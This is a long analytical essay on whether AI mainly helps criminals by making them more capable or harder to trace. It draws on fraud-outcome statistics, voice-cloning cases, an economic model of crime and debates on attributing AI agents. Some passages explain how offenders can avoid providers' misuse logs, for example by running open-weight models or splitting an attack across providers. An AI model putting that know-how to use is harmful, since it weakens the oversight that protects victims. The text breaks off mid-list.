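# Does AI help criminals mainly by making them harder to trace?

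## What it means to trace a crime to a person

Criminals use artificial intelligence (AI) to write scam messages, imitate voices, forge identities and break into computers. Most writing on this misuse treats AI as making offenders more capable, so that they can do more or work faster. A rival view is that AI helps them mainly by making them harder to trace, so that fewer crimes lead back to someone a court can punish. The answer matters for policy because a government worried about capability will want to restrict what AI models can do, while one worried about tracing will care more about records, identity checks and ways of marking AI output.

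Concern about tracing AI crime predates today's chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, the first systematic review of the academic literature on the subject, listed liability and monitoring among the general threats. In *Asking “Whodunnit?” in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which summarised that review for a wider audience, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2019) asked at what point the human actor becomes "delinked" from the crime. His examples were possibilities drawn from the literature, including drones and submarines that smugglers could program to leave no link to whoever sent them. "Delinked" is imprecise, because several links join a crime to a person and each needs its own evidence. Establishing those links is called attribution, which means tying an act to the account, machine, person or organisation behind it.

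### One fraud from report to sentence

An ordinary case with no reported use of AI shows the links one at a time. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, described it in *Romance fraudster who scammed over £400,000 from victims jailed* (2022). From 2005 to 2021, a London man, Fredrick Diji, used fake profiles on dating sites to win people's affection, then invented emergencies and asked them for money.

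The first step is detection, which means somebody notices that a crime has happened. In Diji's case, this took fifteen years. One victim paid him more than £100,000 over 14 years and, according to the Australian news site OUTinPerth, learned only from police officers that the person at the other end did not exist. The investigation began in 2020, when a victim in Surrey came forward.

Detectives then traced the Surrey victim's bank transfers to an account, and the account to the home that Diji shared with Raquel Johnson, who had been passing money through her own bank account. They could do this even though the dating profiles were false, because the account belonged to a real person whose address could be found.

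Officers seized several devices at that address. Two people lived there and shared logins, so finding a device did not show who had typed a given message. Much of the evidence of who wrote what came from the pair's own exchanges, in which they plotted and made up stories together. Chats and emails on the devices also revealed 80 victims of romance fraud, most of whom officers could not have found from the original complaint.

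The remaining question was intent. Most fraud in England and Wales is fraud by false representation, which the ONS (the Office for National Statistics) describes as making a representation one knows to be untrue or misleading. Someone who borrows from a lover and fails to repay has not necessarily committed this offence. Diji often told his victims that the money was a loan, but the devices held the forged death certificates and travel papers he had sent to support his stories. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to defraud, among other charges, and received eight years. Johnson admitted money laundering and received three years and nine months.

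Even when police know who the suspect is, intent can be the hardest part to prove. In a 2026 case, the City of London Police investigated a man who had taken £28,488 from three men he met on dating apps, always promising to pay it back. A detective on the case said this was not a misunderstanding or a civil dispute. Investigators recovered messages showing that he used the apps solely to get money, and a web search about whether someone can go to jail for romance scamming.

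### Where cases fail, and what "untraceable" means

Any of these links can break. The figures below cover England and Wales in the year to March 2025. The survey estimate comes from the ONS and the rest from the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*.

| Stage | Frauds |
|---|---|
| Survey estimate of frauds against individuals | 4.2 million |
| Reports from the public to Action Fraud, the national reporting service | 299,046 |
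| All recorded frauds, including reports from industry bodies | 1,225,778 |
| Referrals to police forces for investigation | 50,715 |
| Closed with no suspect identified | 12,552 |
| Closed with a suspect and a willing victim but too little evidence | 13,026 |
| Closed with a charge or summons | 5,530 |

The rows cover different sets of cases, since many of the closures concern frauds from earlier years and the survey excludes businesses. Even so, the largest drops in the number of cases plainly come before any detective starts work, because most victims never report and the national bureau passes on only reports that contain a viable lead. Among the cases that forces did close, slightly more ended because the evidence against a known suspect was weak than because there was no suspect. That does not mean identification is easy, since the bureau had already screened out the least promising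 reports. The Home Office blames gangs operating from overseas and the anonymity of online fraud, which leaves little tangible evidence such as CCTV footage.

No newer official count of fraud outcomes exists yet. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) left out its fraud chapter while the City of London Police moved to a new reporting system. The ONS survey estimate has meanwhile risen to 4.5 million for the year to June 2026.

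So when someone calls an offender untraceable, they may mean any of four things.

The crime may be **undetected**, as Diji's were for most of his career. A crime also goes undetected when the victim blames the loss on bad luck.

The offender may be **unidentified**, meaning that people know of the crime but cannot name who did it. Criminals use aliases to avoid being identified, though an alias often protects them less than it seems to. An affidavit from the U.S. Department of Justice (2019) describes a fraudster whose victim knew him as "Tony Wilson". Agents compared the victim's records with those of banks, the mail and the money-transfer firm Western Union, and the investigation eventually showed which conspirator had been using the name. Investigators may also identify a gang's lower members but not those above them. McGachy (2026), in *Basingstoke man jailed after using deepfake technology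 to launder money*, reported on a romance fraud in which callers used a deepfake voice, one made or altered by AI to pass for a real person's, to match photographs they had sent. Two men in England went to prison for laundering the proceeds, much of which they had sent to contacts in Ghana. McGachy mentions no conviction for the calls.

Investigators may identify an offender but be unable to arrest him. *Nigerian National Indicted for Role in Romance Scam and Money Laundering Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, describes a man from Abuja whom a grand jury indicted in January 2024 over the alleged theft of more than $2.5 million. Officers arrested him fifteen months later, when he flew into Dallas. An offender who never makes such a trip gains little protection from a tool that hides his name.

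Finally, the person who set events in motion may be known but **not legally responsible**. This can happen with AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. *‘Hard AI Crime’* uses the term "hard AI crimes" for acts by an agent that would be intentional crimes if a human did them, but for which no human meets the present tests of criminal responsibility. This is a different problem from anonymity, and it arises later. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that someone must tie the AI's action to a human before anyone can ask whether that human acted wrongfully.

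### Capability uplift and concealment uplift

Researchers use "uplift" to mean what an offender gains from AI compared with the best means available without it. Capability uplift means the offender can do more, or can succeed more often, faster or more cheaply. Concealment uplift is the gain from being less likely to be identified and punished.

Offenders had plenty of ways to hide before AI, so AI's effect on concealment should be compared with those methods. Do and Selvadurai (2025), in *Future Crime*, list virtual private networks (which mask a user's internet address), encrypted messaging and the dark web. They add that criminals who want to work with others need a persona their partners can recognise, which gives investigators something to follow however good the criminals' tools are.

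Voice cloning shows why it is hard to separate AI that makes criminals more capable from AI that makes them harder to trace. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, reported a case in which the deception relied entirely on the imitated voice, and cited a marketing professor's view that a familiar voice lowers our defences. The software made the scammers more capable, but it also kept the caller's own voice off the line, and a recording of that voice might have helped the police trace the caller.

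Older technology also helped criminals both persuade victims and hide from them. ROCU, the police network of regional organised crime units, reported in July 2026 on a gang that used iSpoof, an online service that made calls appear to come from a bank. The false number hid the callers from their victims, but anyone who could investigate the service could still find evidence against them. After police took down most of iSpoof in 2022, they looked for its users and linked losses of up to £277,000 to people contacted through one man's account. Notes on an accomplice's phone and a cryptocurrency account added to the evidence.

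Cloned voices have not reliably kept suspects out of custody either. The Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026) describes the arrest of a former state treasurer, members of his family and a bodyguard on suspicion of extorting judges and governors. In Greece, a gang that imitated victims' relatives took an estimated €1 million or more before police arrested two of its members, according to enikos.gr's *To ελληνικό FBI «ξεσκέπασε» AI απάτη-«μαμούθ»* (2026). *Η νέα πιο επικίνδυνη τηλεφωνική απάτη* (ΝΙΑΚΑΡΗ, 2026) reports that police caught the pair in the act with €30,000. These cases show that disguising a voice leaves other links to a suspect intact, but not how often the disguise works, because unsolved cases mostly don't make the news.

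Two questions help to pull the gains apart, and they serve as the test in everything that follows:

- Would the offender still want the tool if capture were impossible? If so, it gives capability uplift.
- Would the offender still want it if it added no skill, speed or volume? If so, it gives concealment uplift.

Software that translates a scam script into fluent Danish helps a criminal commit fraud but doesn't make him harder to trace, while software that strips an author's habits out of a text only helps hide who wrote it. Cloning a daughter's voice helps with a fake kidnapping call whether or not the police are listening, because the story needs her voice. The clone also disguises the caller, but he could do that with an ordinary voice changer or by paying someone else to call, as the iSpoof gang did. It therefore makes him harder to trace only to the extent that it hides him better than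 those methods would.

Deceiving a victim for long enough to move the money counts as capability because it is part of carrying out the crime, while deceiving them afterwards so that no report reaches the police counts as concealment. One weakness of the test is that it depends on offenders' motives, which they rarely record. Their motives usually have to be inferred from what they buy and which precautions they take. If the answer to both questions is "yes", the test also doesn't show which gain is larger, and the rival view depends on that.

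Not every AI tool can be used in every fraud. The ONS found that the offender and victim had no contact in 79% of fraud incidents in the year to March 2025, and that 39% of the remaining incidents began with a telephone call. On those figures, a cloned voice could have been used to start about one fraud in twelve.

### Routes to concealment and the remedies for them

A synthetic identity is made up of invented details, or a mix of real and invented ones, and matches no actual person. Opening an account with one hides the link between the account and the person using it. Banks verify an applicant's identity through a know-your-customer check before opening an account, and AI can supply the face or document the check requires. If Johnson's account had been in a synthetic name, the transfers from Surrey would not have led to a real person, and the detectives would have had to keep following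 the money until a real person spent it.

Laundered content is text, code or media that someone has passed through AI so that it no longer shows who made it or where it came from. Investigators can sometimes identify a writer or programmer by habits of style, a technique called stylometry, and rewriting can remove those habits. However, none of the published accounts above mentions such evidence, and the investigators in those cases relied on evidence from money and devices.

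AI agents put distance between the offender and the crime, and how much they hide depends partly on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, where the provider can record what users do. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where its developer can't see how it is used. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis, describes a hypothetical scenario in which an unknown user hides behind a proxy or a shell company, or uses an open model that requires no account. Even the instructions that started the agent would then be hard to find.

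There are three remedies for these routes. The first, forensic attribution, infers the likely source of something an offender leaves behind, such as a text, a piece of malicious code or a doctored video. It needs no cooperation from the offender or the maker of the AI, but its evidence is often probabilistic.

Logging relies on the provider's records instead. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) defines agent attribution as working out which operator deployed an agent from an observed interaction. It treats the company hosting the model as the natural place to look, since that company could suspend the operator and an authority with the proper legal process could obtain the account details. But an account doesn't by itself identify the person using it, as the shared logins in Lambeth showed, and a privately run open-weight model may leave no provider's log.

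Watermarking places a hidden statistical signal in AI output so that software can recognise it. Content credentials openly state a media file's origin and edits in a signed record attached to the file. Do and Selvadurai include compulsory watermarks among the legal responses to deepfakes. A basic watermark shows that a particular kind of model produced a recording, which may expose a fake kidnapping, but it does not reveal who asked for it.

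## Three views of what AI gives offenders

Most writers on criminal AI mention both that it makes offenders more capable and that it helps them hide, but they rarely try to rank the two effects. Together, they supply the premises for three positions. The first is that AI mainly hides offenders, the second that it mainly makes them more capable, and the third that it gives most of them little and leaves some more exposed than before.

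### Concealment first

The view that AI mainly makes offenders harder to trace starts from how little skill they needed even before AI. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how cybercrime changed from a craft into a service trade. In the 1980s, a few skilled enthusiasts built their own tools. In the 1990s, beginners used tools others had written, often with little idea of how they worked. Sellers later found that running the tools for customers was more profitable than selling them. In this arrangement, called cybercrime-as-a-service, a customer can rent hijacked computers from one group and buy access to a company's network from another.

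Safety was harder to buy. A supplier knows something about his customer, and anyone hired to make calls or collect money can later talk to the police. As an argument, the view runs like this:

1. Before AI, an offender who lacked a skill could rent it, so lack of skill stopped few people who had money to spend.
2. Renting a skill did not remove the risk of being identified. It could add to that risk, because each supplier or helper was one more person who knew something.
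3. AI can take over many of the tasks that used to bring the offender or a helper into view, such as talking to victims or showing a face to a bank.
4. People who expect not to be traced are readier to commit crimes.
5. So the main thing AI adds is a lower chance of being identified, since skill was already for sale.

No single author sets out all five steps. The third and fourth come from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early forecast of how criminals and states might misuse the technology. Many tasks require a person to communicate with others, be seen by them or be physically present, and someone who automates such a task can stay anonymous. The forecast's example is an assassin who sends an autonomous weapon instead of firing a handgun, and so never has to visit the scene or look at the victim. The paper predicted that attacks would become harder to attribute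 and that some people would therefore be more willing to carry them out.

That prediction treats two motives as one. The assassin is harder to find, but he also feels less for a person he never sees, and he would feel less even if the police were certain to catch him. Only being harder to find is concealment uplift. If distance from the victim makes people readier to offend, step 4 supports the conclusion less than it seems to.

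*How to Count AIs* strengthens step 3 by claiming that starting a new copy of an AI model is "millions of times easier" than stealing a person's identity or setting up a company to hide behind. The figure is rhetorical, but starting a copy does take less effort. The article also argues that because anyone who runs an AI agent risks being held liable for what it does, even people with lawful aims will prefer agents that are hard to tie to them. If so, ordinary customers will create demand for untraceable agents, and a criminal who uses one will not stand out.

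Liu and Xu, in *The Structural Dilemma of AI-Driven Cybercrime*, extend the argument from investigation to prosecution. They believe AI "dilutes" responsibility. A malicious program may act months or years after someone releases it, which makes it hard to prove that the release caused the harm. Even experts cannot always foresee what an AI system will do, so a court may struggle to find that a defendant knew or should have known. The people who developed the model, built a tool on it, hosted the tool and used it may have had only ordinary business dealings with one another, but the law on joint crime requires a shared intention. Liu and Xu accept that some prosecutions will succeed, but expect the proportion to fall because these obstacles compound.

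They acknowledge that the person at the end of the chain, who uses the tool, is typically an intentional criminal with full responsibility. Someone who tells an AI system to write phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, plainly meant to deceive. Diluted responsibility therefore mostly helps the developers and hosts further up the chain, unless the user can also hide his instructions. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a case in which responsibility is diluted at the other end, because an AI agent uses online job platforms to hire people who do not know that they are helping to commit a crime. This may leave a responsibility gap, in which the law can hold nobody to blame.

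### The proposed loop

Some writers expect the problem to feed itself. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work that covers risks from AI, describes the gap in attribution as self-reinforcing:

- More capable AI makes more autonomous agents possible.
- More autonomous agents create more doubt about who is behind an act.
- That doubt weakens deterrence.
- Weaker deterrence encourages more misuse.

This is a chain rather than a loop, because more misuse does not by itself make AI more capable or agents more autonomous. A loop would need a link from the last step back to an earlier one, and the most likely link is workload. According to *Who Owns This Agent?*, investigators' existing methods are good enough for a single incident, and "the problem is throughput, not feasibility". Each incident needs its own inquiry across several organisations, with separate records and permissions, and agents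 can generate incidents faster than people can investigate them.

The paper compares this with the handling of software flaws. Submissions to the main public catalogue of flaws rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The US standards agency NIST adds technical details to the entries. It processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, far more than in any earlier year, but its backlog still grew. If AI crime overwhelms detectives in the same way, they will trace a smaller share of offenders, deterrence will weaken and misuse will rise again.

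But if the loop works by overloading investigators, it doesn't require agents to be hard to trace. A large number of clumsy, easily traced frauds would have the same effect, because nobody would have time to trace them. Greater capability would then help conceal each offender by increasing the number of offenders to investigate.

The link between deterrence and misuse is also uncertain. Weaker deterrence changes behaviour only if fear of capture was holding people back, which may not be true of someone defrauding foreigners from a country that ignores the victims' complaints. Liu and Xu argue that software cannot fear punishment, so the threat has to reach whoever builds or deploys it, and that a tool that costs little to make is hard to control once it is circulating. They conclude that deterrence has to shift towards developers and be combined with technical controls.

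### Models whose makers report nothing

In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) makes the narrower argument that attacks run on Chinese models are harder to trace and stop than attacks run on models from the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Lee, who studies Asian geopolitics and technology for a think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology, reasons that this is because the companies behind the Chinese models do not report criminal incidents involving their products. Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of attackers misusing their models, which can alert victims and show investigators where to look. Without such accounts, Lee argues, hackers escape the authorities' attention and the number of attacks keeps growing.

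His examples mostly concern hackers linked to the Chinese state, including those suspected of an intrusion into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026. These hackers have little reason to fear arrest at home, but if exposed they could lose access to their targets, and perhaps their government could no longer deny involvement. An ordinary fraudster who lives where the police could arrest him might value a model that does not report its users because it helps him avoid arrest.

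Another problem with using Lee's argument to support the concealment view is that a hacker who uses no AI model leaves nothing in any provider's records either. Lee has good reason to think that some models expose their users less than others do. But to show that using AI hides attackers better than working without it, he would also need to show that the AI itself makes them harder to trace, for instance by removing the habits that identify a particular group. Developers also don't always choose to stay silent about misuse, since they may not know of any when attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers.

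Lee's own evidence also includes a gain in capability. He cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open-source models to scout targets and write malware.

### Who holds the strong form

Few authors hold the strong form of this view, that AI helps offenders by hiding them rather than by making them more capable. Liu and Xu come closest, describing AI's effect on cybercrime as a dilution of responsibility instead of a change in the nature of the crime. Yet they also write that AI attack systems are growing exponentially in speed, scale and complexity. Kwok, in *AI agents now commit and conceal cybercrimes on their own*, warns that attribution is starting to fail because an agent's traces no longer lead clearly to one person. He too begins with capability, noting that agents don't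 tire and that one operator can have them make thousands of small decisions. Kwok founded Humanity, a digital-identity company, and proposes an identity-verification layer for people and agents, so he has a commercial interest in this diagnosis.

Most authors say that AI makes offenders both more capable and harder to trace. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted attacks that would be more effective, more finely targeted and harder to attribute. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue that agents lower the barriers to attack and let one operator pursue many targets at once. They also expect agents to obscure who is responsible. They give the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where about 17,000 people were behind more than 1.5 million agent accounts, or nearly ninety each. Investigators who identified an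 agent there could still have trouble finding out whose it was. Csernatoni and Pawlak think existing methods of attribution can still work in such conditions, though with more difficulty and more risk of false signals from machines.

Saying "both" leaves open which gain is larger, and sometimes one piece of work delivers both. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses a spying group that the security company Bitdefender named SilkParasite. Bitdefender found seven families of remote-access tools, which let an intruder control a computer from elsewhere. Two of them shared a design, although one was written in the programming language Go and the other in C++. Bitdefender suspects that the group gave AI the same specification twice, but concedes that the similarity doesn't prove it.

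Writing the same tool twice takes labour, and AI adds to a group's capability by reducing that labour. The group may have wanted the second version for concealment, so that analysts would not connect its operations. But a spare version also keeps an operation going after defenders learn to block the first, and the group would want that even if nobody were trying to identify it. Uren expects that grouping attacks by their shared features, a usual early step in attribution, is "about to get a lot harder".

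### Capability first

People who put capability first can accept that AI hides some offenders. They deny that this is where most of the benefit lies, and their argument has two halves, one about how much AI adds and the other about how little risk there was to take away:

1. Online crime takes labour. Someone has to find victims, write to them in their own language and keep the conversation going.
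2. AI does this work cheaply, so more people can offend and each of them can reach more victims.
3. Most online offenders were unlikely to be caught before AI, because victims seldom report these crimes and many offenders live beyond the reach of the victims' police.
4. Concealment is worth no more to an offender than the risk it removes.
5. So most of what AI gives these offenders is capability.

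The first two steps answer the claim that skills were already for sale. Hiring help costs money, and the bill grows with each victim who needs an individual reply. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* quotes Chester Wisniewski of the security firm Sophos, who says that criminals can now generate thousands of attacks in an hour. He also says that AI corrects language mistakes that used to give scammers away, such as writing to someone in Portugal in Brazilian Portuguese. In his view, AI mostly makes familiar crimes more widespread and creates few new ones. Sergey Shykevich of Check Point, another security firm, adds that AI lowers the bar to entry, so criminals no longer need to be professionals.

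In *Criminal AI doesn't need super hackers*, McKee (2026) argues that talk of fully autonomous attackers distracts from the real issue, which is that AI is "making ordinary criminals more productive". He works for Rapid7, which, like Sophos and Check Point, sells security products. These firms see many attacks, but they also benefit when customers expect more attacks.

Sources that don't sell security software describe the problem similarly. Axios' *AI is reinventing crime and cops aren't ready* reports that off-the-shelf AI lets small crews attempt schemes that once needed a state's resources. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, studies where AI could make crimes more likely to succeed, or let criminals automate them and aim at more targets. Anthropic examined misuse of its own models and concluded that people no longer need the highest level of technical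 skill to run every stage of a cyberattack. The publication Just Security sees the main change as the possibility that one deployment of highly autonomous agents could do the work of a whole organisation. It adds that such agents could be harder to detect and disrupt because they keep changing their behaviour, so in this account concealment is a by-product of autonomy.

The second half of the argument is about risk. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, observes that cybercriminals often live in countries that protect them from retribution by foreign victims. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement. If *p* is the chance that a crime leads to punishment and *F* is how much the offender would lose if punished, then perfect concealment is worth only *p*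 × *F* per crime.

In an invented example, one fraud in 500 leads to a punishment the offender would pay £50,000 to avoid. The risk therefore costs him £100 per fraud, which is the most that any disguise could save him. If a fraud brings in £1,000 on average, a tool that lets him commit two in the time of one earns him another £900 after allowing for the extra risk. His gains from greater capability can keep growing until he runs out of victims or has trouble moving the money.

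People who put concealment first can reasonably reply that a low risk of punishment per crime can add up to a high risk over a career. If each fraud carries a separate 1-in-500 chance of punishment, an offender who commits 100 of them has about an 18% chance of being punished at least once, and one who commits 1,000 has about an 86% chance. Capture also ends the offender's income from future frauds, a loss these figures don't include. An offender who uses AI to commit more crimes therefore has more reason to hide, so AI can make concealment more valuable even if it doesn't help with hiding.

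The argument is also strongest for the kind of offender it describes, a stranger abroad whose victims seldom complain. Someone who extorts money from people in his own town runs a much larger risk of being caught for each crime, so a convincing disguise might help him more than the ability to commit more crimes.

### Little gain, or more exposure

The two views so far both assume that offenders get something substantial from AI. Sceptics question that. Some of them add that using AI can make an offender easier to catch:

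1. Most offenders already relied on ready-made scripts, templates and services, which work and take little skill to use.
2. For such people a general AI model is often no great improvement, and adapting it to a criminal business takes effort.
3. Many of the most capable models are hosted, so the provider can refuse a request and can record the ones it answers against an account.
4. An offender who works without AI has no such company looking on.
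5. So AI gives many offenders little, and leaves some of them more exposed.

Hughes and colleagues treat cybercriminals as much like small technology start-ups, which adopt new tools piecemeal and often fail with them. In a model they take from earlier work, a new criminal technique needs favourable starting conditions, a way over the barriers to entry, and then a way to grow past any bottlenecks. It does best where defenders are weak, and competition for the same victims or resources eventually limits its growth. AI might help at some of these points and make no difference at others. For many criminal businesses, the obstacle to growth is dull work such as administration, customer management and turning stolen goods into cash, so better code alone would not help them much.

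They name two possible futures. In the more disruptive one, the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person could buy an AI system that does the work of a criminal gang and let it run. The milder one, "Vibercrime", is named after vibe coding, in which people describe a program in plain language and let AI write it. In this future, AI makes it easier to get started in cybercrime but leaves the criminal economy much as it was. What they found on underground forums looks closer to Vibercrime. They also doubt that AI will replace other criminals as a teacher, because newcomers to hacking value company and belonging as much as knowledge.

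This argument covers only the cybercrime underground, which Hughes and colleagues studied. They set aside serious organised crime and state hackers, who have more money to spend on adapting new tools and, in the case of organised criminals, perhaps more to lose from arrest. It is also mainly an argument against large gains in capability. An offender who learns nothing useful from a chatbot might still use AI to hide. The University of Edinburgh's summary of the study, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, lists the hiding of patterns that defenders look for as one of AI's most successful uses, though escaping an automated filter is different from escaping the police.

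How much AI exposes an offender depends on where the model runs. *Who Owns This Agent?* argues that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, because they use the same sorts of accounts, networks and communication systems and leave much of the same data behind. Agents are hard to trace because the evidence is split between the victim, who sees the harmful act but not the account behind it, and the provider, which has a record of the account but cannot see what the agent did outside its systems. The same problem arises with human attackers. Using a hosted model therefore creates another source of evidence, the provider's records, although someone still has to work out which provider to ask and what to ask for.

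Offenders can avoid providers' logs by leaving hosted models. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* regards these logs as the clearest source of information on how attackers use AI, but expects that source to shrink. Attackers have reason to abandon hosted models if open-weight ones become about as cost-effective, if providers' safeguards get in the way too often, or if most attacks succeed without the best models. They can also divide an attack among several providers, so that each sees only a part. An offender who runs his own model leaves no provider logs, but he is then roughly as traceable as he was without AI, unless the model also helps him hide in some other way.

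### The questions that divide them

Each of the three views can be right about some offenders, because a teenager on a hacking forum, an overseas fraud gang and a government spy start with different skills and have different reasons to fear being identified. Which view best describes AI's effect on crime as a whole depends on four factual questions.

1. *How much risk of capture was left to remove?* If most online offenders ran almost no risk before AI, hiding them better changes little and the capability view gains. The concealment view needs a sizeable group whom fear of being traced was holding back, or who were being caught in numbers that AI could reduce.

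2. *What do offenders use AI for?* Writing, translating and finding victims would mostly count as capability. Paying extra for disguise, or for a model that keeps no records, would suggest that concealment matters to them. If few offenders use AI for anything important, the sceptics are right about that group.

3. *Do false identities and agents break the trail?* A false face may get an offender through a bank's identity check and still leave a phone, a payment or an accomplice for detectives to find. The concealment view needs AI to defeat investigators who follow those other links, and to do it better than older methods such as stolen documents and hired helpers.

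4. *Do new records restore the trail?* Logs, identifiers for agents and marks on AI output could make an offender who uses AI easier to find than one who doesn't. That depends on whether the records cover the models offenders choose, and on whether anyone matches them to the crime before they are deleted.

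## How much risk of capture was left to remove

### What hiding is worth for a single crime

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) set out economists' standard model of how the risk of capture affects crime. He assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Offenders in the model only have to respond roughly to what a crime offers and what they risk by committing it, and they don't need perfect knowledge or the ability to calculate quickly.

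Becker's offender gets an income from the crime and, if a court convicts him, pays a penalty. AI could change several parts of that income, so it helps to adapt the model by separating them:

expected gain = *sG* − *C* − *pF*

Here *s* is the chance that the crime succeeds, *G* is what it brings in if it does, and *C* is the cost of the effort. As before, *p* is the chance of punishment and *F* is the punishment's cost to the criminal in money. Capability uplift raises *s* or *G*, or lowers *C*. Concealment uplift lowers *p*, which can add at most *pF*.

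Suppose, using invented figures, that a fraud brings in $50,000 when it works, works one time in ten and costs $2,000 to attempt. Punishment would cost the offender $500,000, and each attempt carries a 0.3% chance of it. On average he takes $5,000 per attempt, spends $2,000 and loses $1,500 to the risk of punishment, which leaves him $1,500. If AI hid him perfectly, he would make $3,000. If it doubled his chance of success instead, he would make $6,500. The table repeats the calculation for higher risks.

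| Chance of punishment | Without AI | With perfect concealment | With doubled success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $1,500 | $3,000 | $6,500 |
| 0.6% | $0 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| 1% | −$2,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 2% | −$7,000 | $3,000 | −$2,000 |
| 30% | −$147,000 | $3,000 | −$142,000 |

Concealment adds *pF* and doubled success adds *sG*, so on these figures concealment is worth more only when the chance of punishment exceeds 1%. At 30%, the fraud loses so much on average that a sensible offender would not attempt it, and doubling his success rate would hardly help. But a tool that cut the risk from 30% to 0.3% would give the same fraud an average profit of $1,500. The concealment view is therefore strongest for crimes that people now avoid because they expect the police to catch them, and these won't appear in any statistics until somebody starts committing them.

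The $500,000 penalty is probably too high for an ordinary fraudster. Becker converts a prison term into money by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value he places on his lost freedom and consumption, so the same sentence is a larger penalty for someone who could earn more outside. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Theft, Property Destruction & Fraud* reports an average federal sentence of 23 months for these offences, online or not, in fiscal year 2025. A quarter of offenders avoided prison. If prison were the only penalty, a person serving the average term would have to value each month of freedom at more than $21,000 for the total to reach $500,000. With a penalty of $250,000, concealment would not be worth more than doubled success until the chance of punishment reached 2%.

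A failed attempt to hide can also make the punishment worse. Federal judges increased 20% of these sentences because the offender had used sophisticated means to carry out or conceal the crime. Another 14% of offenders received shorter sentences for substantial assistance, which usually means helping to investigate or prosecute someone else. Their sentences fell by 69% on average. An arrested accomplice therefore has a strong reason to name the others, and an offender who replaces him with software avoids that risk.

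### What hiding is worth over a career

A small risk per fraud adds up over a career, as the earlier 1-in-500 example showed. If AI lets an offender attempt ten times as many frauds in the same time, his risk per attempt has to fall about tenfold to keep his overall risk the same.

That example left out the income he loses when capture ends his career. To include it, suppose he plans *N* attempts, each with an independent 0.3% chance of punishment, but stops for good if he is punished. The number he can expect to make is then (1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*) / *p*. For 500 planned attempts, that comes to about 259. Multiplying the expected number of attempts by the gain from each gives his expected earnings over the whole career, still in invented figures:

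| Planned attempts | Chance of punishment without concealment | Without AI | With perfect concealment | With doubled success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14% | $70,000 | $150,000 | $302,000 |
| 500 | 78% | $389,000 | $1.5 million | $1.68 million |
| 1,000 | 95% | $475,000 | $3 million | $2.06 million |

With a constant 0.3% risk of capture per attempt, perfect concealment starts to help an offender more than a doubled success rate at about 600 attempts. A very low risk per crime therefore doesn't show that AI helps the most prolific offenders mainly by making them more capable, and AI may create more such offenders.

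Real attempts are not independent. According to the Home Office, investigators in England and Wales link similar frauds when they believe the same suspects are responsible, and a single package sent to a police force can contain hundreds of offences. Each additional victim may provide the clue that makes the whole package worth investigating, in which case *p* rises with volume. *F* may also rise with volume, since US federal judges increased a third of sentences for theft, property destruction and fraud because of the number of victims or the harm they suffered.

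### How often online offenders face charges

The available figures for England and Wales, which again cover the year to March 2025, put the risk near that in the top row of the first table. Computer misuse is the legal category that includes hacking and spreading viruses.

| Offence | Charges or summonses as a share of recorded offences |
|---|---|
| Computer misuse | 0.11% |
| Fraud | 0.45% |
| All crimes with a victim, excluding fraud and computer misuse | 6.3% |
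| Theft | 7.3% |
| Robbery | 7.5% |

The computer misuse rate is based on 61 charges or summonses and 55,576 recorded offences. The two online rates are rougher than the others because they compare cases closed during the year with offences recorded during it. They also vary from year to year, and a year earlier they were 0.30% for fraud and 0.36% for computer misuse. The Metropolitan Police had trouble submitting its latest data, so the Home Office expects that force's total to rise.

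Charge rates are lower still when measured against all crimes, including unreported ones. The 5,530 fraud charges equal 0.13% of the 4.2 million frauds the ONS estimated from its survey. For computer misuse, the ONS estimated 663,000 incidents in the year to June 2025, or about 11,000 for every charge. Charge rates for offline crime have meanwhile improved. The Home Office reported rates of 9.1% for theft and 10.5% for robbery in the year to March 2026.

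US figures for complaints, arrests and sentences come from agencies that count different things, so they can be compared only roughly. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Even if all 4,804 federal cases in the Sentencing Commission's figures were online crimes, there would be only one for every 210 complaints. The risk of capture could be higher than that, because state courts also convict fraudsters and one federal case can cover many complaints. But few of those federal cases involve hackers. The Defender Services Office (2024) summarised a Sentencing Commission study in which people who had used hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web made up less than 1% of the federal caseload. Computer fraud accounted for 4.1% of federal white-collar convictions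 in TRAC's *White Collar Crime Convictions for September 2025*.

The best-known American estimate is older. Eoyang, Peters and colleagues, in *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 paper for the think tank Third Way, compared arrests for cybercrime in 2016 with the 298,728 complaints that IC3 received that year. No single database held the arrests, so they added together:

- 581 arrests by state and local police for hacking
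- 251 arrests by the Secret Service for cybercrime
- an assumed number for the FBI's field offices, which had made 105 arrests for computer intrusion in 2014 and 49 in 2015.

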